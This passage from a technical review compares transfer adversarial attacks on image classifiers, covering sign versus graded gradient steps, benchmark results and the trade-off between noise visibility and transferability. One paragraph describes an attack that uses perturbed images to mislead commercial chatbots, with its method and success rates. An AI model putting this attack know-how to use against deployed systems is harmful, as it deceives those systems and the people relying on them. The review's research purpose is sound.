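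Jiang and Chen also measured how well gradient signs agree between models, using 500 images, to learn why diverse inputs (random resizing and padding) help attacks from ordinary surrogates but harm those from adversarially trained ones. For an ordinary ResNet-50, averaging the gradient over 20 transformed copies raised the cosine between the surrogate's signs and the victim's by an average of 0.0053 across three victims. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is a net gain of about 400 matching signs out of 150,528. In separate transfer tests, diverse inputs raised the success rate of attacks from this surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6%.

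For three adversarially trained surrogates, the cosine fell by an average of 0.0004, and the change was clear in only two of nine pairs of models. One of these surrogates lost about 10 points of success in the transfer tests. Jiang and Chen caution against treating such a small change in alignment as the explanation. They report changes in the cosine but not its absolute level, so it is also unclear whether an improvement of 0.0053 is proportionally small or large.

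Along the ten-step attack path, the average sign alignment and the success rate changed in the same direction for all eight pairs of models tested. For individual images, the correlation between the change in alignment along the path and whether diverse inputs changed the outcome was typically 0.22, compared with 0.02 when alignment was measured only at the original image. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between images. The sizes of the victim's gradients and curvature could each account for some of the rest, but this experiment compared only signs.

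### An experiment that could settle it

A more direct test would keep the surrogate's signs and change only where the sizes go. At each iteration, the attacker would take the absolute values of the surrogate's gradient, rearrange or replace them, and put the original signs back:

| Sizes used | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| The surrogate's own, in place | Baseline |
| All equal | Whether grading the steps helps at all |
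| Shuffled over the whole image | Whether it matters which values get the large steps |
| Shuffled within small patches | Whether only the region matters, or the exact pixel |
| Taken from another surrogate | Whether models share the sizes |
| Taken from the victim | How much perfect knowledge of the sizes would add |

Shuffling the sizes doesn't change their mean, the largest entry or the Euclidean length of an unclipped step, so a difference in transfer couldn't come from a longer step. The attacker would have to use one fixed shuffle per image, because a new shuffle at every iteration would even out the total movement and bring the attack closer to a sign attack. Steps that use sizes from another model would need rescaling to the same length. The final noise would need measuring in every case, because clipping can change it.

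If attacks transferred clearly better with the surrogate's gradient sizes in place than with those sizes shuffled, then keeping only the sign would discard useful information. If they transferred equally well, the benefit of a graded step would have to come from its length or its distribution of sizes. The 2022 version of the sigmoid attack, which reverses the order of the sizes, may have come close to this test by accident. But the reversal may be a misprint, and sampling and momentum may have hidden any effect of the order.

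The test should include a single-step attack that uses the full budget and a many-step attack with and without momentum. If the victim's loss is close to linear, equal sizes should work better than graded ones in the single-step attack, even when the graded sizes come from the victim. If graded sizes worked better there, curvature would be the likely reason. If they worked better only over many steps, and adding momentum removed their advantage, the gain would come from how the attack combines gradients along the path.

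## How much of the improvement comes from replacing the sign?

Nearly all papers that replace the sign report better transfer, but most of their attacks also differ from the baseline in other ways. Any of those differences could change the success rate, so the reported gains don't isolate the effect of replacing the sign.

### What else the papers changed

The table compares each attack with the sign attack that its paper used as the main baseline.

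| Method | Gradients per iteration | Length of a step before clipping | Blur | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh with Adam (AI-FGTM) | Same | Different, rises over the attack | 9 by 9 instead of 15 by 15 | Different |
| Staircase | Same | About 15% longer | Same | Same |
| Raw gradient, fixed length | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Raw gradient, adaptive | Same | Up to about twice as long | Same | Same |
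| Sigmoid rescaling with sampling | 13 instead of 1 | About 10% longer | Same | Same |
| RGD | Same | Set separately | None in either | Sums all gradients, unlike PGD |
| MDCS | Same | Full step 2 to 4 times as long | Same | Nearly the same |

Of the attacks in the table, only the fixed-length attack of Cheng and colleagues replaces the sign without changing anything else. Its advantage on ordinary victim models disappeared when both it and the sign-based attack used momentum.

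The paper on sigmoid rescaling includes a control, a sign attack with the same sampling. Compared with that control, rescaling adds little to an attack that already uses momentum and input changes. In the AI-FGTM ablation, most of the gain comes from the smaller blur and the increasing step size. RGD and MDCS have no control like the one for sigmoid rescaling.

Tuning also favours AI-FGTM, the adaptive raw-gradient attack and the MDCS rule of Tao and colleagues.

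Two attacks with the same budget may also use different amounts of it. I-FGSM leaves much of its budget unused when its steps cancel, so a change that makes it add more noise may help even if the direction is no better. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the staircase without momentum fools the twelve victims 25.7% of the time, and two sign attacks do slightly better. FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step, reaches 28.7%, and a variant of I-FGSM with longer steps and extra gradients from other classes reaches 26.7%.

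Wang and colleagues also warn that some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Skipping the rounding should favour raw-gradient attacks only very slightly, because rounding removes only their smallest changes. If the changes follow a Gaussian distribution with a root-mean-square of 5 levels, rounding sets about 8% of them to zero, but these account for less than 0.1% of the rise in loss. JPEG compression alters an image much more than rounding does and could affect the comparison.

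### Results under common settings

Wang and colleagues maintain TransferAttack, a software library of transfer attacks. Their benchmark is the broadest independent check on the methods that replace the sign. It uses a ResNet-50 surrogate, the usual budget of 16 levels and ten steps, and the standard photographs reduced to 224 by 224 pixels.

The seven ordinary victim models are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers. The five defences are an adversarially trained model, a model protected by added random noise, and three systems designed to clean the image before classifying it.

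The next table compares each attack that replaces the sign to a similar attack that keeps it. A positive number means the replacement transferred better. These averages exclude the surrogate, so they are lower than the ones Wang and colleagues report, which include it.

| Replacement | Sign attack | Ordinary victims (points) | Defences (points) | All twelve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | I-FGSM | +5.4 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
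| AI-FGTM | MI-FGSM | −2.8 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | MI-FGSM | +3.4 | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| SMI-FGRM | VMI-FGSM | +0.2 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| SMI-FGRM | EMI-FGSM | −3.6 | +3.1 | −0.8 |

SMI-FGRM is the sigmoid attack with momentum and sampling. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM both combine gradients from several nearby points and then take the sign. EMI-FGSM's points lie along the direction of the previous gradient.

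The staircase attack shows the largest gain, but in the only comparison where neither attack uses momentum. The sigmoid attack beats both of its sign-based counterparts by about 3 points against defences, but has no consistent lead on ordinary victim models. AdaMSI-FGM changes the momentum parameter as well as the sign, so even its 1.8-point gain may not come from replacing the sign. NI-FGSM, which keeps the sign and only computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, does about as well, scoring 35.0% to AdaMSI-FGM's 34.9%.

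These controls are still imperfect. Every attack in the benchmark uses the same surrogate, images and budget, but not the same number of gradients, and each has some parameters of its own. The benchmark also doesn't measure noise.

Wang and colleagues criticise AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM for not outperforming VMI-FGSM, which they take as evidence that earlier papers made unfair comparisons. But VMI-FGSM computes several gradients per iteration and AI-FGTM computes only one, so this comparison is also unfair. AI-FGTM still performs worse than MI-FGSM, which is a more suitable baseline for it.

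They also conclude that optimisers which converge faster tend to transfer better, and cite AI-FGTM as one example, but their own results for AI-FGTM don't support this. Tao and colleagues report another counterexample, AutoAttack, a strong white-box attack often used to test defences. It fooled a ResNet-50 surrogate 99.5% of the time but Inception v3 only 13.9%, less often than I-FGSM did.

### Changes that matter more than the sign

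Replacing the sign changed the benchmark average by at most 4 points, while other changes move it by tens of points. The table gives success rates for images built on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 16, from two sets of results published in 2026.

| Attack | Tao and colleagues (%) | Wang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| Staircase | – | 24.6 |
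| MI-FGSM | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| Sigmoid rescaling with sampling | – | 67.0 |
| MEF | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| OPS | 98.2 | 98.7 |

(The close agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Tao and colleagues' results for diverse inputs and for the blurred gradient match the benchmark's to the last digit on all seven models they share, so some of the figures probably come from the same runs.)

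MDCS adds 5.0 points to MI-FGSM in this test, while the gap between MI-FGSM and OPS is 61.9 points. MEF and OPS get their results mainly by changing where the attack computes its gradients.

MEF looks for a broad region of high loss. It samples points around the current image and shifts them towards lower loss, where the attack is weaker. It then uses the gradients at the shifted points to raise the loss across the whole neighbourhood. To save computation, it reuses gradients from the main attack to shift the points.

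OPS varies the surrogate by applying random transformations to the image before the network receives it. A network combined with a rotation or resizing step behaves like a slightly different network, so the attacker gets many related surrogates from one model. OPS also adds random perturbations to the image and combines the resulting gradients.

The argument for broad regions is that two models' loss surfaces are similar but don't line up exactly. Suppose the surrogate has a narrow peak, where the loss is 10 − d² at a distance d from the top, and a lower but wider one, where it is 8 − d²/9. If the victim has the same peaks shifted by 3 units, an image at the top of the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 1 on the victim, while an image at the top of the wide peak has a loss of 7.

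Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe two ways of measuring how flat a region is. Written in terms of the classifier's loss J, with all points x′ lying within a distance ξ of the adversarial image, they are

$$\Psi_0=\max_{x'}\big(J(x^{adv})-J(x')\big),\qquad \Psi_1=\xi\,\max_{x'}\lVert\nabla J(x')\rVert_2 .$$

The quantity Ψ₀ is the largest drop in loss nearby, and Ψ₁ is based on the steepest slope nearby. Either can mislead an attacker who looks at too small an area, because the loss may be flat there but steep just outside it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore combine the two.

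It is less certain that flatness itself causes the better transfer, since attacks that search for flat regions often also average many gradients. In the benchmark, GNP penalises steep gradients and reaches 38.9% on the twelve victims, 5.8 points above MI-FGSM. GRA averages gradients from nearby points without an explicit penalty on steepness and reaches 65.4%. It also shortens the step for pixel values whose gradient keeps changing sign, so its advantage doesn't come from averaging alone.

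Averaging can improve transfer more than a new update function can. Suppose the best estimate of the victim's gradient is a scaled-down copy of the surrogate's. The sign step has an average cosine of 0.64 with the surrogate's gradient, so a step of the same length along that gradient would raise the victim's loss by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as much, and clipping would reduce that advantage.

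Now suppose that only a share s of the surrogate gradient's squared length is common to other models, and that averaging N gradients shrinks the rest as if it were independent noise. The common share becomes

$$s'=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/N}.$$

With s = 0.01 and N = 20, the common share rises to 0.17, and the gradient's cosine with the common part roughly quadruples, from 0.10 to 0.41. Gradients from one network have many errors in common, so the real improvement will be smaller, but the possible gain is still much larger than the gain from replacing the sign.

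MEF and OPS compute more gradients than MI-FGSM, which explains part of their lead. The benchmark also includes changes that need no extra gradients during the attack. Wang and colleagues ran these on MI-FGSM by default, so they keep the same sign step.

| Change to MI-FGSM | Average success on twelve victims (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Blurring the gradient | 33.9 |
| Giving more weight to gradients from skip connections | 42.1 |
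| Random resizing and padding | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning the surrogate first | 85.8 |

Random resizing adds 12.4 points, and using more of the gradient that comes through skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of a network's layers, adds 8.9. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of real images. It adds 52.6 points and comes within 5 points of OPS, but the attacker must do the fine-tuning first.

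Blurring changes average success only slightly because it lowers success on ordinary victims by 3.2 points but raises it on defences by 6.2. A paper that changes the blur along with the sign can therefore report a gain or a loss depending on the victims tested.

Building the images on four convolutional surrogates at once, still with sign steps, also raises success on the four transformers, from 22.8% to 54.4%. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks from different categories because an attacker can combine them. That advice matters when choosing an attack, but the comparison still shows the size of each effect.

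### Sign steps in current attacks

Tao and colleagues call sign-based optimisers the de facto standard. They note that recent attacks on models that combine images and text use more elaborate ways to vary the inputs and coordinate changes to both, but the four such methods they review still use PGD to update the image.

Newer work also keeps the sign update and tries to improve the gradient estimate instead. For example, the bias correction of Yu and colleagues maintains three perturbations for each image and updates all of them with sign steps.

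The attack on chatbots by Jia and colleagues averages gradients over versions of the image with different brightness and colour balance, and combines the losses of five surrogates. It then moves every pixel value by one level according to the sign of the result. The main experiments use 300 steps within a budget of 16. The attack was targeted, and counted as successful when another language model rated the chatbot's description as matching the target image. It succeeded 86.3% of the time on six open models and 75.0% on six commercial ones.

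In a smaller test on the commercial models, raising the number of iterations from 100 to 300 increased average success from 69.5% to 85.5%, and success was 84.5% at 500. I-FGSM, by contrast, transfers much worse after 20 iterations than after 2. The two results aren't directly comparable because targeted attacks generally need more iterations, but attacks can clearly still transfer well after hundreds of sign steps if the gradients are good.

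### Habit or low cost?

Attacks may still use the sign partly out of habit. Most attacks in the benchmark's other categories build on MI-FGSM by default, so someone who invents a new transformation or loss gets the sign step without choosing it. Even Jia and colleagues, whose main theorem covers only ordinary gradient steps, use sign steps in the attack itself. If the sign made these attacks worse, few of the published experiments would show it.

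The other explanation is that taking the sign does little harm once the gradient estimate is good. The controlled comparisons mostly fit this, since the gains from rescaling, from the fixed-length raw gradient and from the staircase method in untargeted attacks all shrank or vanished when the base attack was stronger. It also agrees with the theoretical case where the loss is nearly linear and the attack has a per-pixel budget, so only the gradient's signs matter.

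The gain shrinks partly because of a ceiling effect. OPS fails on only 1.8% of the images on Inception v3, so the 0.9 points that MDCS adds halve the failures. Defences give a better test because they leave more room for improvement. MDCS raised OPS's success rate from 58.3% to 58.5% against an adversarially trained model, and from 65.3% to 66.6% against the defence that adds random noise. These gains are also small, even though MDCS had the advantage of longer steps.

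Low cost is therefore the better-supported explanation for untargeted attacks on image classifiers. The question is more open for attacks on models that combine images and text, where MDCS improved even one of the strongest attacks.

Using the sign can add a lot of noise even when it lowers the success rate only slightly. With 300 steps of one level and a budget of 16, a pixel value whose gradient has a random sign at every step moves across the whole permitted range and ends, on average, about 8 levels from where it started.

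## Must a less visible perturbation transfer less well?

When the pixel budget is the only limit, an attacker loses nothing by adding noise that doesn't help the attack. Once visible noise is also penalized, the sign step is no longer the best choice, and the attacker has to decide which pixel values to change less.

### Putting a price on noise

Let ĝ again be the best estimate of the victim's gradient. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the victim's loss but counts the squared size of the noise as a cost, at a rate c:

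$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\; \hat g\cdot\delta-\frac{c}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

(The critics of the sign don't set the problem up this way, so what follows is a new derivation from these assumptions and not a published result.) Both terms are sums over pixel values, so the attacker can solve the problem for one value at a time. Increasing δᵢ slightly gains ĝᵢ and costs cδᵢ per unit of movement. The two balance at ĝᵢ/c, unless that lies outside the budget:

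$$\delta_i=\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,\min\!\Big(\epsilon,\;\frac{|\hat g_i|}{c}\Big).$$

With c = 0.5 and a budget of 16, an entry of 12 would change its pixel value by 24 levels, but the change is limited to 16 by the budget. An entry of 2 changes its value by 4 levels, and an entry of 0.1 by 0.2. As c approaches zero, every value with a nonzero entry changes by the full budget, and the rule becomes the sign step. For larger c, the change grows in proportion to the entry until it reaches the budget, then stays constant. Tanh gives nearly the same curve, but levels off gradually instead of at a sharp corner.

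Squared size is a convenient penalty because PSNR depends only on it, but it ignores where the noise falls. An attacker could account for location, as the perceptual attacks do, by giving each pixel value its own c, high in clear sky and low in grass, where noise is hard to see. If c is low enough in the grass, every value there moves to the edge of its allowed range, which is the same change the sign step makes.

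The table shows how much is lost by using the rule if the entries of ĝ are Gaussian and the budget is 16. The first column gives the smallest entry that still gets a full-size change, as a multiple of the root-mean-square entry. The last column is for the cruder option of keeping the sign and lowering the budget until the noise is as large as it is under the rule.

| Smallest entry moved to the edge | Rise in loss kept (%) | Root-mean-square change (levels) | PSNR (dB) | Rise kept by a smaller sign step (%) |
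|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sign step) | 100 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 13.8 | 25.4 | 86 |
| 1 | 86 | 11.5 | 26.9 | 72 |
| 2 | 60 | 7.7 | 30.4 | 48 |
| 4 | 31 | 4.0 | 36.1 | 25 |

Reducing the noise by 3 decibels removes 14% of the rise in loss, and reducing it by another 3.5 removes a further 26%. A sign step adds as much noise for a tiny gradient entry as for a large one, so the attacker can first cut back the changes for tiny entries with little effect on the loss. After that, the attacker has to cut the changes that contribute most of the rise in loss.

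Along this curve, a less visible perturbation transfers less well. An attack can improve both stealth and transfer if it is not yet on the curve because it puts noise in pixel values where its gradient gives little information about the victim. A better estimate of ĝ also allows both to improve, because it raises the whole curve. Curvature in the victim's loss can do the same. If the loss bends downwards by the same amount h for every pixel value, the best change becomes ĝᵢ/(h + c), clipped to the budget. Moving from the sign step towards ĝᵢ/h then reduces the noise and raises the loss.

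### AI-FGTM at matched success

In AI-FGTM, the attack that combines tanh with Adam, lowering the factor λ inside tanh reduces the perturbation. Zou and colleagues report that with λ = 0.65, half its usual value, their version of TI-DIM fooled other models about as often as TI-DIM itself with 40% less perturbation. TI-DIM's mean perturbation is 10.46 levels, so theirs would be about 6.3. They show this in graphs but give no table of success rates for this setting, so it's hard to say how close the match was.

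The update rule suggests that the perturbation shrinks most where the gradient is erratic. Over ten iterations, halving λ reduces the movement of a pixel value with a perfectly steady gradient from 15.8 levels to 14.5, or by 8%. For a value whose gradient alternates in sign, the movement falls from 4.4 levels to 2.5, or by 43%. Reducing the erratic values more is desirable if an erratic gradient is weak evidence about the victim model.

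At the usual λ of 1.3, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack improved on both counts:

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Root-mean-square change (levels) | SSIM | Success on six defended models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 26.81 | 11.6 | 0.78 | 41.3 |
| The same with AI-FGTM | 28.64 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 45.2 |
| NI-TI-DIM | 26.83 | 11.6 | 0.77 | 41.7 |
| The same with AI-FGTM | 28.63 | 9.4 | 0.82 | 44.1 |

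(The root-mean-square changes are conversions from the average PSNR.)

In the ablation, most of the extra transfer came from changes other than tanh and Adam. A sign attack with the smaller blur and a budget of 13 levels would therefore be a fairer baseline. It should produce about as much noise as AI-FGTM, but Zou and colleagues didn't test it.

The fixed-length raw-gradient attack of Cheng and colleagues is a clearer case because it changes only the sign function. With momentum, it reduced the noise with little loss of transferability. The staircase weights of Zhang and colleagues shift movement from small gradient entries to large ones, which makes the attack stronger instead of the image cleaner.

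### Other attacks at the same budget

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured both transfer and visibility for 25 attacks and variants, all with a budget of 16 and most with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Each attack used only its own central technique, so diverse inputs, for example, were tested without momentum. The success rates below are averages over four unseen models: DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception v3 and a vision transformer.

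| Attack | Success (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3 | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 62.8 | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 48 |
| DI (diverse inputs) | 76.2 | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |
| TAP (rewards smooth noise) | 58.2 | 25.7 | 0.560 | 0.314 | 85 |
| FIA (disrupts important internal features) | 86.2 | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 140 |
| RFA2 (surrogate trained on adversarial images) | 87.0 | 27.1 | 0.720 | 0.185 | 70 |
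| CDA (trained noise generator) | 94.6 | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

Random resizing and padding raise PGD's success by 22 points and leave PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS almost unchanged. Momentum raises success by less than 9 points and lowers PSNR by more than 3 decibels. Some of that drop may come from the number of iterations, since the momentum attacks ran for 10 and most of the others for 50.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealthiness "may be at odds with transferability", because almost every attack looks worse than PGD and the most transferable ones tend to be the most visible. Their figures give this only limited support. Across all 25 attacks, the correlation between PSNR and average success on the four models is −0.35, but most of that comes from five attacks that train a network to produce the noise. Without those five, the correlation is −0.06, and the attacks that transfer better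 are slightly less visible by LPIPS.

Among the other 20 attacks, only one of the five measures, FID, shows a clear trade-off, with a correlation of 0.60. But FID may be misleading here because it compares images by their features inside an Inception network. An attack that transfers well will probably disturb those features even if a person sees no difference.

*Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) supports the idea that the amount of noise and the quality of the gradient are largely separate. It reports PSNR values between 26.6 and 27.1 decibels for nine attacks, including MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and PGN, which looks for flat regions of high loss. With the usual budget of 16 and ten steps, momentum would produce about 26.6 decibels from purely random gradients, so the update rule seems to set the amount of noise almost regardless of the gradients. Yet the attacks transfer very differently. In tests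 by Tao and colleagues, images built on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 36.3% of the time with MI-FGSM and 85.4% with PGN. The PSNR values of these two attacks in *Adversarial Example Soups* differ by only 0.3 decibels.

*Adversarial Example Soups* mainly proposes averaging several adversarial versions of the same picture. For DIM, an attack that uses diverse inputs, one form of averaging raised the SSIM from 0.67 to 0.85 and the PSNR from 26.9 to 31.9 dB, which means the root-mean-square change fell from 11.5 levels to 6.4. For VMI-FGSM, the PSNR rose by only half a decibel, perhaps because the versions were nearly identical. The paper claims that averaging also improves transfer.

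Averaging several versions of a perturbation, each made with sign steps, gives a result close to that of the penalized rule. A pixel value keeps its full change where the versions agree, and the changes cancel where they disagree. If each version takes the sign of ĝᵢ plus Gaussian error, the average over many versions is an S-shaped function of ĝᵢ, much like tanh. An attacker can therefore get graded noise while still using sign steps.

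Tao and colleagues say that five measures improved as they raised the step factor γ in MDCS: average Euclidean distortion, PSNR, SSIM, multi-scale SSIM, and LPIPS. That can hardly be right for PSNR. At γ = 0.25, the smallest value they tried, ten steps can move a pixel value by at most 4 levels in total, so the PSNR must be at least 36 decibels. To improve on that, the longer steps would have to produce far cleaner images than any of the sign attacks above while fooling the victim model almost half the time. "Improvement" may simply mean that the numbers went up, which for distortion would mean the images got worse. If the noise does grow with γ, raising γ far beyond 2 degrades the image and gains almost nothing in transfer.

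Smoothing the noise has no consistent effect on the scores. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) compares seven attacks at 16 levels and finds the best PSNR and SSIM for C-GNC, probably because that attack applies Gaussian smoothing. TAP, which also favours smooth noise, has almost the worst SSIM in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### What people notice

These scores matter only if they predict what a viewer sees. There is little evidence that they do, and much of it concerns other kinds of attack.

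*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) provides the most direct test of a sign attack. Eight people looked at one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 images from each source.

| Images | Judged original (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5 |
| DiffAttack | 57.0 |
| GI-FGSM, a sign attack with momentum | 19.2 |
| The paper's own attack, on an image generator's latent code | 19.0 |
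| P2FA, which changes pixels directly | 11.5 |

The viewers identified about four in five of the sign attack's images as altered. They were looking for alterations, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer. The study was small, and the paper presents its results as a rough signal. DiffAttack's images were much harder to detect, but viewers still suspected 43% of them, compared with 8.5% of the unaltered images.

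*SCOOTER* reports a much larger study, with 346 participants and more than 34,000 ratings. It counts an attack as imperceptible if viewers' average rating of how modified its images look is within 0.2 of their rating for real photographs. None of the six attacks it tested met this standard. Three change colours and three use diffusion models. None has a pixel budget, so the result doesn't apply directly to sign attacks, but it suggests that dropping the budget isn't enough to hide the changes.

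Pixel distance can also misrank attacks by visibility. In *SemanticAdv* (2019), 77 people saw an original and an altered image side by side for two seconds and chose the more reasonable-looking one. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the altered image half the time. They chose it 39.1% of the time when the attack had edited an attribute of the picture. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they chose it 30.3% of the time, so it was easier to spot even though it searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

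Zhao and colleagues asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images. The students rated images from trained noise generators lowest, which matches the computed scores. This supports using the scores to compare kinds of attack that differ greatly. It gives weaker support for relying on them when the gap is smaller, like the 1.8 decibels between TI-DIM and AI-FGTM. Zou and colleagues report no test with viewers.

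Adversarial noise can also fool the measures. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) takes cases where a measure's ranking of which of two distorted images was closer to the original matched that of human viewers, then alters one of the images to reverse the measure's ranking. Small perturbations were enough for both SSIM and LPIPS. FGSM's perturbations had an average PSNR of 42.5 decibels against SSIM, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels, and a similar average against one version of LPIPS. Because LPIPS uses a neural network, noise designed to fool networks could raise its score more than a viewer would think justified.

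For these reasons, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures instead of one. It also notes that FID is sensitive to preprocessing and sample size when the set of adversarial images is small. All nine measures are computed, so they don't show how much noise a viewer would notice. A useful experiment would reduce one sign attack's noise in stages and find the PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS at which viewers can no longer tell its images from the originals.

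### Equal budgets, unequal noise

When attacks are compared at equal budgets, one that uses its whole budget counts as no more visible than one that uses half. Even for the same attack, PSNR can differ between papers. MI-FGSM has a PSNR of 26.95 in *Adversarial Example Soups* and 24.85 in the tests of Zhao and colleagues. That difference is larger than the improvement AI-FGTM made over TI-DIM. If both papers used 16 levels, it must come from other settings, such as the step size.

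*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability Enhancement* (2025) shows how much a larger budget can buy. It tests a conventional attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at three budgets:

| Budget (levels) | Success (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.863 |
| 8 | 15.4 | 0.788 |
| 16 | 43.4 | 0.603 |

For a fixed attack, then, better transfer does mean less stealth. The paper's own method edits a latent code and makes most of its changes to the main subject. It succeeded on every image with an SSIM of 0.781, while the conventional attack at 8 levels had about the same SSIM and succeeded on 15.4%. Comparing the method with the conventional attack at 16 levels would have shown a smaller gap in success but a large gap in SSIM.

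Comparing attacks at equal noise could also change the conclusion about momentum. In the tests of Zhao and colleagues, MI-FGSM would need a budget of about 11 levels to reach PGD's PSNR. By the table above, cutting the budget from 16 to 11 levels would lower the conventional attack's score on DenseNet-121 by about 17 points. MI-FGSM led PGD on that model by only 6 points. The two experiments used different attacks, so the estimate is rough, but momentum's advantage there could easily disappear. The advantage of diverse inputs would hardly change, because their PSNR is already within 0.2 decibels of PGD's. AI-FGTM's lead over TI-DIM would probably grow, because TI-DIM would need a smaller budget to match AI-FGTM's noise.

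A fairer comparison would run each attack at several budgets and plot its success rate against the noise it actually produced. One attack would clearly be better if it fooled more victims at every noise level. If the curves crossed, the choice would depend on how much noise the attacker could accept.
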